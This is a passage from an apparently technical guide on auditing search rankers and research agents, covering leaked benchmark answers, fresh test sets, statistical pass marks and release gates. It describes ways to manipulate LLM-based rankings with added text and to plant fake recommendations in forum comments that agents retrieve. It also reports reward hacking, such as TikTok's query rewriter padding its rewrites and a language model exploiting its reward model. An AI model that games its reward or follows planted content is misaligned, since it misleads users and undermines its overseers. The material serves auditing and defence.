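The agents mostly did better on the questions with leaks, but those questions might have been easier. Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. That would change the score on the whole exam by at most half a point, which matters only when systems have very close scores. The full effect of leaks could be larger, because the check covered only one website and recognised copies only by their addresses.

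Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, extended the search to other sites and distinguished three kinds of leak:

| Leak | What the agent finds | How the study detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A search result whose address points to a benchmark or exam site | Matching addresses against a list of patterns |
| Question context | A page with the question's wording or its source passage, but no answer | Longest run of text shared with the question, divided by the question's length |
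| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and its answer | A language model compares the page with the question and answer |

The language model's decisions were checked by hand. On one dataset, all the answer leaks it reported were real, and it had found 83% of those present. The address patterns are cruder because they include words as common as "test" and "question", so some of their matches are probably false positives.

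The main experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent, on six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, the agent found an explicit answer for 24% of questions and got about 95% of those right. Excluding those questions lowers its score from 87% to about 85%. Its prediction was right 19% of the time at the step where it found the answer, and 79% of the time one step later. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because the study counts a step without a prediction as wrong. Finding only benchmark metadata or the question's context did not reliably help.

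The paper's estimate that contamination inflates scores by up to 4% is less convincing. It appears to come from 149 HLE questions. The agent scored 24.8% on the full set and 20.8% on the 77 questions where no benchmark address came up. Those 77 may have been harder, and the standard error of their score is about 4.6 points. Wang and colleagues did not rerun the questions with the leaks blocked.

An agent can also find a leaked answer that it doesn't need. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have added much. A specialised search engine can still return leaked answers. An agent from the company Valyu found none on MedQA, but its engine includes the medical database PubMed, which is the source of the questions in PubMedQA. The paper gives the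 agent's leak rate on PubMedQA as 65% in one place and 78% in another.

### Fresh questions

Blocking pages doesn't help if the model can answer from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5, without tools, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions in at least one of four attempts. A high score on a search benchmark can therefore reflect memory as well as searching.

In another test, six models searched a fixed collection of documents from which the researchers had removed everything that supported the right answer. On average, the models solved 6.2% of the questions, compared with 26.1% without search. The researchers concluded that agents use search mainly to confirm guesses. But an agent that drops an answer it can't support may be behaving sensibly, and a score based only on right answers counts this as a failure.

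The team then wrote 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days. Reviewers rejected a question if they found enough older pages with the same answer to replace the recent ones, or if one of three testers could solve it within 30 minutes. No model got more than 2% right from memory. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp scores.

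Harder questions are an unlikely explanation, since people using only web search solved 30% of BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. This comparison serves the same purpose as BM25 in the example above. It is imperfect because a search tool built for agents may cover recent pages less well than the search engines people use.

Some models also changed rank. DeepSeek v3.2 came last on BrowseComp and sixth on the fresh questions, while GLM 5.1 went from fourth to seventh. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With only 11 models, the difference between these correlations could easily be due to chance, so the drop in scores is the stronger result.

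The questions are now public on Hugging Face, and newer models will learn the facts behind them. The team's method for writing and checking questions will therefore stay useful to auditors longer than the questions will.

### Running the audit

Someone outside the team that builds the system should hold the questions and labels. The developers hand over a frozen system and get back only the types of results that both sides agreed on beforehand. The holder also has to track where the questions go, because running a hosted model sends them to its provider and a search agent passes parts of them to a search engine. Contracts with these companies should forbid them from keeping the questions or training on them. Publishing an agent's search logs can also leak the questions.

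Before the first run, the holder should write down how many times the audit set can be used and which decision each use will inform. Every run that returns a score counts as a use, including a rerun after a bug fix. A breakdown by topic also counts if the developers see it, because it shows them where to tune.

For agents, the safest test environment is a fixed collection of pages that the auditor has searched for leaks, although this can't test how the agent performs on the live web. On the live web, the auditor should block known copies of the questions and log all queries, URLs and full page text. Date filters are only a partial safeguard. Perplexity's, for example, relies on dates in page metadata and can miss pages that have none.

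The auditor should then search the logs for text that also appears in the test set. *Agent2World* (2025) did this for an agent that writes simulation programs, looking for any run of ten tokens shared by the retrieved pages and the correct program, and found none in 50 cases. Most search questions have answers much shorter than ten tokens, so the auditor should search for the wording of the question and then have someone check whether the answer is on the page. This search will miss paraphrased copies.

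When the search finds leaks, the auditor should block the leaking pages, then rerun the affected questions and a similar number of unaffected ones. The unaffected questions serve as a control, because blocking a large site such as GitHub also removes legitimate evidence. If accuracy falls by 15 points on the affected questions and by 3 on the others, the leaks account for about 12 points of the drop.

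Canary strings are unique codes that dataset authors put in their files so that developers can find and exclude them from training data. They are worth adding, but anyone who copies a file can remove them. Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA with the string removed. Requiring registration to download the file doesn't prevent leaks either, since any registered user can upload an open copy. Whoever maintains the audit can also add a few unscored questions with deliberately wrong recorded answers. A system that returns several of those wrong answers has almost certainly had access to the file.

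Evaluators should retire a test set when they have used it as many times as planned, when copies of its questions appear online, or when models start to answer many of them without searching. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends keeping several test sets and turning the old one into a validation set after each round. Running one unchanged system on the old and new sets shows how much of any change in scores comes from the questions.

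### When the audit's own labels are a proxy

New queries don't help if the labels reward the wrong thing. Another month of clicks still favours whatever the old ranker put at the top. A ranker tuned to a language-model judge can also do well on new queries labelled by that judge, even if assessors would reject many of its top passages.

If a system scores as well on the audit as in training, the rule it learned carries over to new data, but that rule may still be a shortcut that both sets of labels reward. Human labels can reward shortcuts too. For example, assessors told to prefer thorough answers may treat length as a sign of thoroughness, and new assessors given the same instructions will probably do the same.

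The auditor therefore needs to measure at least a small sample in a different way. One option is to give people real tasks, such as finding the notice period in a contract, and record how many get the right answer from the results they see. This is too expensive for thousands of queries, but a few hundred can reveal a large gap between audit scores and task success. If a new ranker raises the audit score from 70% to 80% while the share of people who complete their task falls from 65% to 50%, the audit labels are giving credit for something that doesn't help users.

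## Probing with documents made to rank high

A held-out audit tests a system on ordinary questions and documents, so a ranker can pass it and still fail badly when someone writes a page to exploit it. To test for this with an adversarial probe, the auditor writes a document that should rank low, such as an advertisement for a product that doesn't exist, adds it to a private copy of the collection, and records where it ranks for a set of queries. A high rank means something in the document raises its score without making it relevant. As in the earlier paired tests, the auditor needs a control, such as the same document with the suspect feature replaced by neutral text of equal length.

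### Keyword stuffing, link farms and TrustRank

Website owners exploited rankers for profit long before auditors built probes. One early method was keyword stuffing, or filling a page with popular search words. BM25 limits the benefit. With the settings used earlier, increasing a word's occurrences from 10 to 100 raises its contribution only from 89% to 99% of the maximum, if the page's length stays the same.

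PageRank depends on links from other pages, but spammers can create those pages too. A link farm is a group of pages built to link to a page the owner wants to promote. In ordinary PageRank, the random walker sometimes jumps to a page chosen at random from the whole web, so even a page with no inbound links has a small score. A link farm channels these small scores to the promoted page. If the damping factor is 0.85 and 1,000 farm pages each link only to the promoted page, that page scores 1 + 0.85 × 1,000 = 851 times as much as a page with no inbound links.

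TrustRank, which Zoltán Gyöngyi, Hector Garcia-Molina and Jan Pedersen proposed in 2004, is personalised PageRank that restarts only at a small set of reputable sites chosen by people. A link farm therefore scores zero unless a chain of links leads to it from one of those sites. However, a new, honest site that nobody links to also scores zero, and a spammer can still pass some score to a farm by posting a link in a trusted site's comments. To test whether a graph ranker is vulnerable to link farms, an auditor can add a few hundred nodes that all point to an irrelevant one and see how far that node rises in the ranking.

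### Why some embeddings are close to many queries

Embedding-based retrievers don't count links or words, but they have their own kind of hub, an item that is close to very many queries. Suppose all embeddings have length 1, so that similarity is the dot product. The average similarity of item $x$ to $n$ queries is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x \cdot q_i = x \cdot c, \qquad c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i$$

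An item that points towards $c$, the average query, therefore has a head start on every query.

In high dimensions, even a small head start in similarity is usually enough to outrank a competitor. The similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{D}$ in $D$ dimensions, which is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.03 in 1,024. An item with a head start of 0.1 would therefore beat a given competitor on about 55% of queries in three dimensions, but on about 99% in 1,024. Real embeddings are not random directions, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

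To find hubs, an auditor runs many queries and counts how often each item appears in the top $k$:

$$N_k(x) = \#\{q : x \text{ is in the top } k \text{ for } q\}$$

The average number of times an item appears in the top $k$ results is $k$ times the number of queries divided by the number of items. With 25,000 queries and 5,000 images, an image is the top result five times on average.

### Adversarial hubs

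Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, tested how large this count can get when someone creates a hub on purpose. They slightly altered an ordinary image so that its embedding moved towards the average of 100 captions, added it to a collection of 5,000 images, and searched with 25,000 captions. With the ImageBind embedding model, the altered image was the top result for 21,136 captions, compared with 102 for the most common natural hub.

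On average, the altered image was more similar to the captions used as queries (0.392) than the captions' own images were (0.311). The share of captions for which the right image ranked first fell from 48.4% to 10.9%, but the share with the right image in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, so a team that monitored only the top ten would hardly have noticed the change.

The attack was less effective when the queries were also images. With ImageBind, the hub came first for 5.5% of these queries but reached the top ten for 88%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that images resemble one another more than they resemble text, so a hub has stronger competition. They also attacked a demonstration image search from the database company Pinecone, which held only about 200 images, without access to its exact model. The hub came first for 7.5% of queries there.

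One defence stores a bank of typical queries and lowers the scores of items that are similar to too many of them. This reduced the share of queries for which the general hub ranked first from 85% to zero. But hubs aimed at a single topic still ranked first for 95% of the queries on that topic, because such queries are a small part of the bank.

### Detecting hubs

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner based on the same count. The scanner gives more weight to high ranks and close matches, then measures how far each item's total is from the median. It also checks whether the queries that retrieve an item come from unrelated topics, and whether the item still appears after small random changes to the queries.

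Researchers planted ten hubs in each of two collections of about 5,000 images. The scanner's ten highest-scoring items included nine of the hubs and one false alarm. The top 20 included all ten hubs, so the other ten items were necessarily false alarms. In a collection of a million web passages with no planted hubs, reviewing the top 0.1% would mean reading 1,000 false alarms. All of these passages scored below 10, while the planted hubs had scored 13 to 17, so a fixed threshold could save most of that work. However, the hubs were planted in the smaller image collections and might score differently among a million passages.

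The general scan can miss hubs aimed at one topic. In one test, Habler and colleagues planted ten such hubs alongside 15 harmless general ones, and none of the targeted hubs ranked in the top ten, even though the AUC was 0.995. In a collection of 5,000, an AUC of 0.995 means that about 25 harmless items rank above the average targeted hub, so a high AUC can be useless to people who only have time to check ten. Scanning with queries from the targeted topic found all ten hubs, so an auditor should run the count separately for each topic, starting with those where a false result would do the most harm.

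The scanner can also miss hubs that appear for only a few queries, and the researchers did not test it against attackers who know how it works. It is less accurate when many items are planted. When planted items made up 10% of a collection of computer code, the AUC of the basic count fell from 1.00 to 0.76 because the hubs shifted the median that the scanner compares items with.

### Changing a language model's recommendation

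When a language model writes an answer from retrieved pages, an auditor has to check what the answer recommends as well as how the pages rank. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a method called CORE for changing these recommendations. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok-3 lists of ten products from Amazon's search results and asked for a ranking. They tried to promote the last product in each list, which never reached the top five without changes, by adding text to its description. The most effective kind of text moved it to first place in 80.3% of trials on average.

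The study compared three kinds of text: a string of meaningless characters, an argument for the product, and an imitation of a customer review. A program adjusted the string, using a small open model as a stand-in for the models under test. A language model wrote the arguments and reviews, then revised them after seeing the resulting rankings. The table shows first-place rates for GPT-4o on home and kitchen products, and the share of texts of each kind that 20 people judged to be manipulated.

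| Added text | Moved to first place | Judged manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.0% |
| Meaningless string | 33.0% | 98.5% |
| Argument | 81.0% | 62.1% |
| Imitation review | 79.0% | 18.4% |

The imitation reviews were nearly as effective as the arguments and much harder to recognise.

These rates probably overstate what a seller could achieve in practice. Search Engine Journal's *How Researchers Reverse-Engineered LLMs For A Ranking Experiment* points out that the researchers supplied the product lists through the API and did not test any consumer search product. The target was always among the candidates, whereas a real seller first has to get the page retrieved. The program that revised the texts also used rankings from the model under test, and a seller can't count on that many tries against the same ten competitors.

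The target was also a real product that Amazon had considered relevant, so moving it to first place was not necessarily a mistake. An auditor can avoid this ambiguity by promoting a product that lacks something specified in the query. The 0% baseline suggests that the models mostly kept the order they received. Shuffling the list would show how much they rely on position.

### Planting recommendations in user-generated pages

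Deep-research agents run many searches for one question and write a report with citations. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that these searches often return the same few pages from sites such as Reddit, where anyone can post. An attacker who adds a comment to one of those pages could therefore influence answers to many questions.

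They tested three open agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions in 11 topics. Nothing went on the live web. When an agent's search returned the chosen page, their software added about 13 words recommending an invented business or product to the search engine's short extract. An agent can repeat the recommendation only if it retrieves the page, so

$$P(\text{mention}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{mention} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

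| Agent | Retrieved the page | Named the invention, if retrieved | Named the invention, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The widely quoted range of 38–51% comes from the second column, while users would have seen the invention in 22–37% of reports. Splitting the rate this way also helps an auditor decide what to fix. A low rate in the first column and a high rate in the second means the agent accepts nearly anything it retrieves but rarely retrieves the altered page.

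When the agents retrieved the page, they recommended an invented roadside-assistance service in 45–100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0–30%. In a more varied set of 460 questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM retrieved altered text for 21.5% of them and recommended a non-existent compound for 10%.

The simulation makes the attack easier in some ways. Zhang and colleagues chose each page because the same agent had often retrieved it for the same questions. On the live web, moderators might delete the comment, or the search engine might not index it. The agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger model might be less likely to accept the text. However, in a separate test with full discussion threads, the researchers put the text at the end, where agents are more likely to cut it off. The agents still named the invention in 30–53% of the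 reports for which they retrieved an altered thread.

The team did not attack OpenAI's or Google's research agents because that would have meant publishing false recommendations. It only counted their citations, and user-generated pages made up 12.1% of them for Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% for OpenAI's agent. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) reports an example from a live product, in which a researcher invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real ones. This single success does not show how often the method would work.

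Filters for unusual text don't help much, because the altered extracts had slightly lower perplexity than genuine comments. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would discard the genuine comments first. Blocking user-generated sites stops this attack. Zhang and colleagues argue that blocking them also makes reports worse, but the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They caution that the score may not reflect the loss of first-hand experience. A team whose users ask about medicines might more reasonably accept that loss than one that recommends restaurants.

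Search Engine Journal reports that Google has extended its spam policy to cover attempts to "manipulate generative AI responses" in Search, and began enforcing it along with other spam rules in a June 2026 update. The policy will be hard to enforce against planted comments, because they read like ordinary advice and appear on pages that are otherwise useful. Demoting the whole page would also hide the honest comments. The policy covers only Google's own search, so a company with its own agent still has to test that agent.

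### What a successful probe proves

A successful probe proves that the ranker can fail on that input, but not that it often fails on ordinary documents. A program that tries thousands of variations will probably find a weakness in any neural ranker. For example, the CORE study's meaningless strings, which no honest seller would write, show that the models are brittle. That matters if sellers can edit their own listings, but it is little evidence of how the models rank normal descriptions.

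An auditor can test whether a failure is part of a wider pattern by removing parts of the probe until it stops working, then writing new documents that share only the part that mattered. If an imitation review works because it claims six months of testing, other unsupported claims of testing should also raise a product's rank. The auditor can then check whether real listings with such claims rank higher than assessors think they should. If they do, the pattern is already harming ordinary results.

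Trying the probe on other rankers also helps show how widely it works. Zhang and colleagues' image hubs ranked first for about 76% of captions when the target model had nearly the same image encoder as one of the models used to build them, but for only 0.1–0.2% on the two less similar models. These alterations therefore exploited one family of encoders, although every model was vulnerable to hubs built specifically for it.

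The auditor should also test whether added text can push a good document down. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, pushed documents down by adding optimised text, without access to the users' queries or the target retriever. They warn that harmless edits might have similar effects. An auditor can check this by making routine changes to relevant documents, such as adding a signature or a copyright notice, and counting how many drop out of the top ten.

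### Natural, templated and optimised probes

Natural probes are existing documents that rank high but that assessors reject. Templated probes follow a hand-written pattern, like the foils in the paired tests and the keyword tests on judges. Optimised probes come from an automatic search that repeatedly changes a document to raise its rank.

| Probe | What success shows | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
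| Natural | Users already get this bad result | Several cues may be mixed together |
| Templated | The ranker rewards a known pattern | The pattern may be rare in real documents |
| Optimised | Someone with enough attempts can exploit the ranker | The weakness may not affect ordinary documents |

The right mix of probes depends on who can add or edit documents. For a company's internal search, where only staff can write pages, most of the effort should go into natural and templated probes. A marketplace or an agent that searches the open web also needs many optimised probes, because sellers and spammers have a reason to optimise their own documents in the same way. The auditor should limit the number of attempts to what a real attacker could make. A probe that needs 100,000 queries to a service that blocks users after 1,000 is a minor concern, unless the attacker can build it on a similar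 public model.

Natural probes are a good place to start in either case. The auditor can take the most frequently retrieved items, have assessors identify the irrelevant ones, and write templates based on what those have in common. The best templates can then be starting points for the automatic search.

### Training on known probes

Adding successful probes to the training data as irrelevant documents can teach the ranker another shortcut, because it can lower its training loss just by learning to recognise the probes. If every probe contains a string of odd characters, the ranker can learn that odd characters mean irrelevance and remain just as vulnerable to a fluent review made to rank high. Defences outside training can be just as narrow. The query bank eliminated the general image hub but hardly affected the topical ones, and perplexity filters designed for garbled text fail on fluent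 text.

The auditor should therefore keep some kinds of probe entirely out of training. In an invented example, keyword probes reach the top ten for 60% of queries and imitation reviews for 55%. After the ranker is trained on keyword probes alone, the rates are 5% and 52%. It has learned to reject keyword probes, but imitation reviews work almost as well as before. If the rate for reviews had also fallen to 10%, the training would probably have corrected a more general weakness.

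Optimised probes go out of date when the ranker changes. A string built against the old version may fail against the new one only because the weak point has moved, so the auditor has to search for new strings against the retrained model, using the same number of attempts as before. The test should also include good documents that resemble the probes, such as genuine reviews, because a ranker that has learned to reject imitation reviews may reject genuine ones too.

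## Setting pass marks and monitoring after release

A team needs pass marks to decide from the audit and probe results whether to release the ranker. An example is "no more than one point worse than the current ranker on fresh queries". The team should set these marks before seeing any results, because afterwards it can nearly always find a mark that its ranker meets. Each test also needs enough queries to tell a pass from a fail.

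### Sample sizes

Suppose a ranker's top result answers the question for 70% of queries in a familiar test set, and the team wants to know whether accuracy is 3 points lower on a fresh set. The number of queries needed in each set is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{\delta^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies and $\delta$ is the gap to detect. The values $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ and $z_{\beta} = 0.84$ give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power). With both accuracies near 70%, $n$ is 7.85 × 0.42 / 0.0009, or about 3,700. With only 500 queries in each set, the team could reliably detect only a gap of about 8 points.

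Comparing two rankers takes fewer queries if both answer the same ones. Queries that both get right or both get wrong then cancel out, and the variance is roughly the share of queries on which the rankers disagree. If that share is 15%, detecting a 3-point difference takes 7.85 × 0.15 / 0.0009, or about 1,300 queries, instead of 3,700 for each ranker. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives 969 queries for the same difference in an example with graded scores correlated at 0.5.

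Pairing also helps with the gap between test sets. The team can run the current ranker on both sets and check whether the new ranker's lead shrinks. If the rankers disagree on 15% of queries, detecting a 3-point fall in the lead takes about 2,600 queries in each set.

All these figures assume independent queries, but questions about the same page tend to succeed or fail together. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. A team would then need nine times as many such questions to get the same precision.

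### False alarms and must-pass tests

Running more tests produces more false alarms. With $k$ independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^k$. *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2025) gives the example of six search systems, where comparing all 15 pairs carries a 53% chance of a false alarm.

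Three common corrections differ in strictness. Suppose an auditor tests five cues and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200:

| Correction | Thresholds, from the smallest p-value up | Significant cues |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.010 for all | 1 |
| Holm | 0.010, 0.0125, 0.0167, stopping at the first failure | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.010, 0.020, 0.030, 0.040, 0.050 | 4 |

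Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of any false alarm, while Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. In simulations based on TREC data, Otero and colleagues found that, among the corrected methods, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test with Benjamini–Hochberg detected the most real differences and had a false-alarm rate close to 5% with 50 queries. The correction has to count every test the auditor ran, including those left out of the report.

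A ranker has to pass every check before release. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's written rule. A change ships only if at least one success metric improves significantly and the data show that no guardrail metric has fallen by more than a set margin. Also, no metric may get significantly worse, and checks on the experiment itself must find no problem.

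The guardrail tests need no correction for false alarms, since a harmful change would have to pass all of them. But each added test gives a harmless change another chance to fail. If ten independent guardrails each have 80% power, a harmless change passes them all only 11% of the time. With five must-pass checks, each needs 96% power to keep overall power at 80%, which takes nearly twice as many queries per check.

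A guardrail worded as "no significant drop" is easy to satisfy with a test too small to detect a drop. Requiring the whole confidence interval to stay within the allowed margin prevents this.

### The TikTok query rewriter

*CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) documents a case of reward hacking in TikTok's video search. The query rewriter is a 7-billion-parameter language model that the team retrains every week. When someone searches right after watching a video, the model receives the query and the video and writes a more specific query.

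Nobody can label the best rewrite, so the team built the reward from the relevance model that ranks videos on the live service. This model scores the rewrite against videos that users clicked, videos that they ignored and five random videos. If $S_{pos}$, $S_{neg}$ and $S_{rand}$ are the average scores for the three groups, the reward is

$$r = \frac{S_{pos}^{1.1}}{S_{neg}} \left(\frac{S_{pos}}{S_{rand}}\right)^{0.05}$$

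The formula imitates how the live system combines its scores, so a higher reward should mean better rankings. But it also passes on any bias in the relevance model, which slightly favoured videos that shared words with the query.

The rewriter learned to append phrases that mentioned several things the user might have meant. Clicked videos usually covered more topics than ignored ones, so the extra words raised $S_{pos}$ and left $S_{neg}$ almost unchanged. By the formula, a 5% rise in $S_{pos}$ alone raises the reward by about 6%.

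A length cap made the problem harder to see. The system cut off rewrites at 30 tokens, and the relevance model scored only the part before the cut, so a rewriter that hit the cap on most queries could score as high as one that finished its sentences.

During a pilot, the measures based on the reward kept improving while the rewrites grew longer each week. The team noticed because it also tracked four stability metrics:

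- average length in tokens
- stop rate, the share of rewrites that the cap cut off
- top-10 entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly over the ten likeliest next tokens
- surprisal, which is higher when the model finds its own output less probable

Length and stop rate revealed the drift, and neither was in the reward at the time.

The team then multiplied the reward by $\min(25/L, 1)^{0.05}$, where $L$ is the rewrite's length in tokens, and by a further 0.98 if the cap cut the rewrite off. A truncated 30-token rewrite loses less than 3% of its reward. Even this small penalty can change which rewrites are used in training, which compares the best two of 30 with the worst two.

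To test the penalty, the team trained two models on the same week of data:

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 27.6 tokens | 22.9 tokens |
| Stop rate | 82% | 38% |
| $S_{pos}$ | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Total reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |

The rise in total reward is weak evidence of better rewrites. The total includes the penalty, so applying the 0.98 factor to fewer rewrites would by itself raise the total by about 0.9%, two-thirds of the gain. The rise in $S_{pos}$ is better evidence, though it comes from one run of each version. The penalty reduced the problem, but the cap still cut off 38% of rewrites.

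An automatic gate now decides whether each week's model replaces the deployed one. The total reward, $S_{pos}$ and the ratio $S_{pos}/S_{rand}$ must all improve when measured on the following week's logs, and the stability metrics must stay within fixed bounds. In 20 retraining cycles over five months, the gate promoted 16 models. It rejected three because of stability metrics and one because its total reward fell. The three stability rejections are weak evidence that the gate prevented harm, since the reward measures had hardly moved and the problem did not recur the next week.

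In early March, an upgrade to the relevance model changed the reward. That week's candidate had a higher total reward, but $S_{pos}/S_{rand}$ fell by about 0.6. The candidate should have failed under the published rule, but none of the four recorded rejections matches it. Either someone overrode the gate or the rule in use differs from the published one, so a team should log every override with a reason.

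### Quantities kept outside the reward

The TikTok case suggests that teams must keep some of the quantities they monitor out of the reward. The penalty made length and stop rate part of TikTok's reward, so good values may now only mean that training has optimised them. A rewriter could still list several meanings within 25 tokens without being penalised. The team therefore needs a new measure outside the reward, such as the number of separate meanings per rewrite in a hand-checked sample.

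Users' later behaviour can also serve as an outside measure. In TikTok's A/B tests, people changed their queries significantly less often when the rewriter was active, although the paper gives no figure.

A gate used to select models every week also becomes a target, even if its metrics aren't part of the reward. But the essay *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that selecting models with a test is much safer than training on it. In its example, 10% of candidates are good, and a test passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, so half of the candidates that pass are good. If developers train on the test instead, the share of good ones probably stays near 10%, because the bad ones learn to pass.

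The 50% figure assumes that each candidate is an independent draw. This doesn't hold for a weekly gate, because each model starts from the last one promoted and inherits any fault the gate missed. Suppose one candidate in ten develops a lasting fault and the gate misses half of these. The chance that at least one reaches users within 20 weeks is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Engineers also change the training after a rejection, which brings selection closer to training on the test. According to the essay, using earlier scores to choose the next attempt can cause overfitting, but this is a much smaller problem than training directly on the test.

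A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that what a team leaves out of training determines what it can still measure, and the same is true of what it leaves out of the gate. A team can keep a few measures, such as assessors' ratings of fresh queries or a comparison with a holdback group, out of both training and the gate and check them only every few months. It should also compare each candidate with a frozen early version, because a gate that allows the stop rate to rise by one point over the previous week's model can allow a 20-point rise over 20 promotions.

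### An invented audit

In this invented example, a software company runs a support site with pages written by staff and customers. Its current ranker uses text match alone, and the team wants to replace it with the score from the opening section: 0.6 × text match + 0.25 × recency + 0.15 × scaled degree. The text match comes from a trained embedding model, so it could contain shortcuts of its own.

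Accuracy here means the share of queries with the right page in first place. The team chose the weights using 3,700 familiar queries labelled using clicks. The auditor has 7,400 fresh queries labelled by assessors and sets half aside to test repairs.

| Check | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata shuffling | Shuffling a field does not raise accuracy | Dates: −4 points on fresh queries. Degrees: −3 on familiar queries, +2 on fresh ones | Conflicting |
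| Degree-only baseline | Within 5 points of random order (12%) | 31% on click labels, 14% on assessors' labels | Fail on clicks |
| Paired test: padding added to 250 pages | Average change in text match within ±0.02 | +0.004, with a margin of error of 0.010 | Pass |
| Fresh set | Significantly better than the current ranker | 66% against 65%, with a margin of error of 1.2 points | Fail |
| Probes: 200 with fake links, 200 with fake dates | Upper confidence limit for reaching the top ten below 15% | Links: 46%. Dates: 7% | Fail on links |

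The new score led by 4 points on familiar queries, 70% to 66%. Its lead fell to 1 point on fresh queries, and the true lead there could be zero.

The shuffling results conflict because degree seems useful on one set and harmful on the other. The degree-only baseline suggests that this is because the click labels favour well-linked pages, while the assessors' labels hardly do. The auditor then finds that the log includes clicks on a "popular pages" box above the search results, which lists the most-linked pages. Without those clicks, the baseline falls to 15% on the familiar set and shuffling the degrees no longer lowers accuracy, so the auditor trusts the fresh set.

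The auditor rejects the three-term score. It has no reliable advantage on fresh queries, its degree term makes results worse, and any customer can raise that term by creating pages that link to one another. The date is worth keeping in some form, since shuffling it lowered performance by 4 points.

### Repairing a ranker that fails

Removing a term is the simplest fix and suits cues with no demonstrated value, such as degree on the support site. A cap is better for cues that help but are easy to fake, because it limits how much faking them can raise a score.

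If the fault is inside a trained model, the team can retrain it on balanced or filtered data, though balancing does not always work. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) found that preventing easily learned shortcuts took a smaller share of counterexamples, but that changing this share alone did not prevent others, such as matching words. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared repairs for a language model that had learned to cheat. Filtering its training data kept cheating near zero and preserved performance on the real task. Penalising cheating during reinforcement learning also preserved performance, and the study recommends this when filtering isn't feasible.

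The team can also limit where the ranker operates or how much it controls. TikTok's rewriter adds signals to the original ranking, so search still works if the rewriter fails. When Wen and colleagues replaced the original relevance signal with the rewriter's at the final ranking stage, some engagement metrics rose, but safety problems appeared, and results got worse when the rewriter wrongly predicted what the user wanted.

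Any repair can move the exploit to another cue. On the support site, removing degree raises the success rate of the date probes from 7% to 24%. Two pages show why:

| | Correct older page | Wrong page with a new date |
|---|---|---|
| Text match | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Recency | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Scaled degree | 0.6 | 0 |
| Original score | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Score without degree | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Score without degree, recency capped at 0.10 points | 0.53 | 0.46 |

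The other page scores 0.20 points more than the correct page for its date. The correct page scores only 0.12 points more for text match, so it needed the 0.09 points from its links to win.

Alavi's *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) found the same effect in image classifiers that used both the background and a watermark to identify birds. Training that removed the background cue lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. The repair was still worthwhile because accuracy on the worst group of images rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. But a team that retested only the background would have missed the side effect.

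The auditor should therefore rerun the tests for every cue after a repair, and record changes in scores as well as in rank. In another of Alavi's experiments, a classifier had eight redundant cues, so changing one rarely changed its prediction. Counting changed predictions found nothing in three of five runs, while measuring changes in the score found all eight cues.

Rerunning old tests won't find exploits that nobody has seen before. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write counselling replies, using a reward model that predicts which reply psychologists would prefer. They collected the exploits the language model found and retrained the reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs of replies that demonstrated them. In the next training run, the language model exploited the new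 reward model too, mostly in different ways, which is another reason to search for new probes after each repair.

Baldo and colleagues had more success with penalties that they updated throughout training. Every five steps, a language model read a sample of replies and could add a penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seemed to favour. Late in training, the average score on an outside benchmark was 3.84, compared with 3.39 without the penalties.

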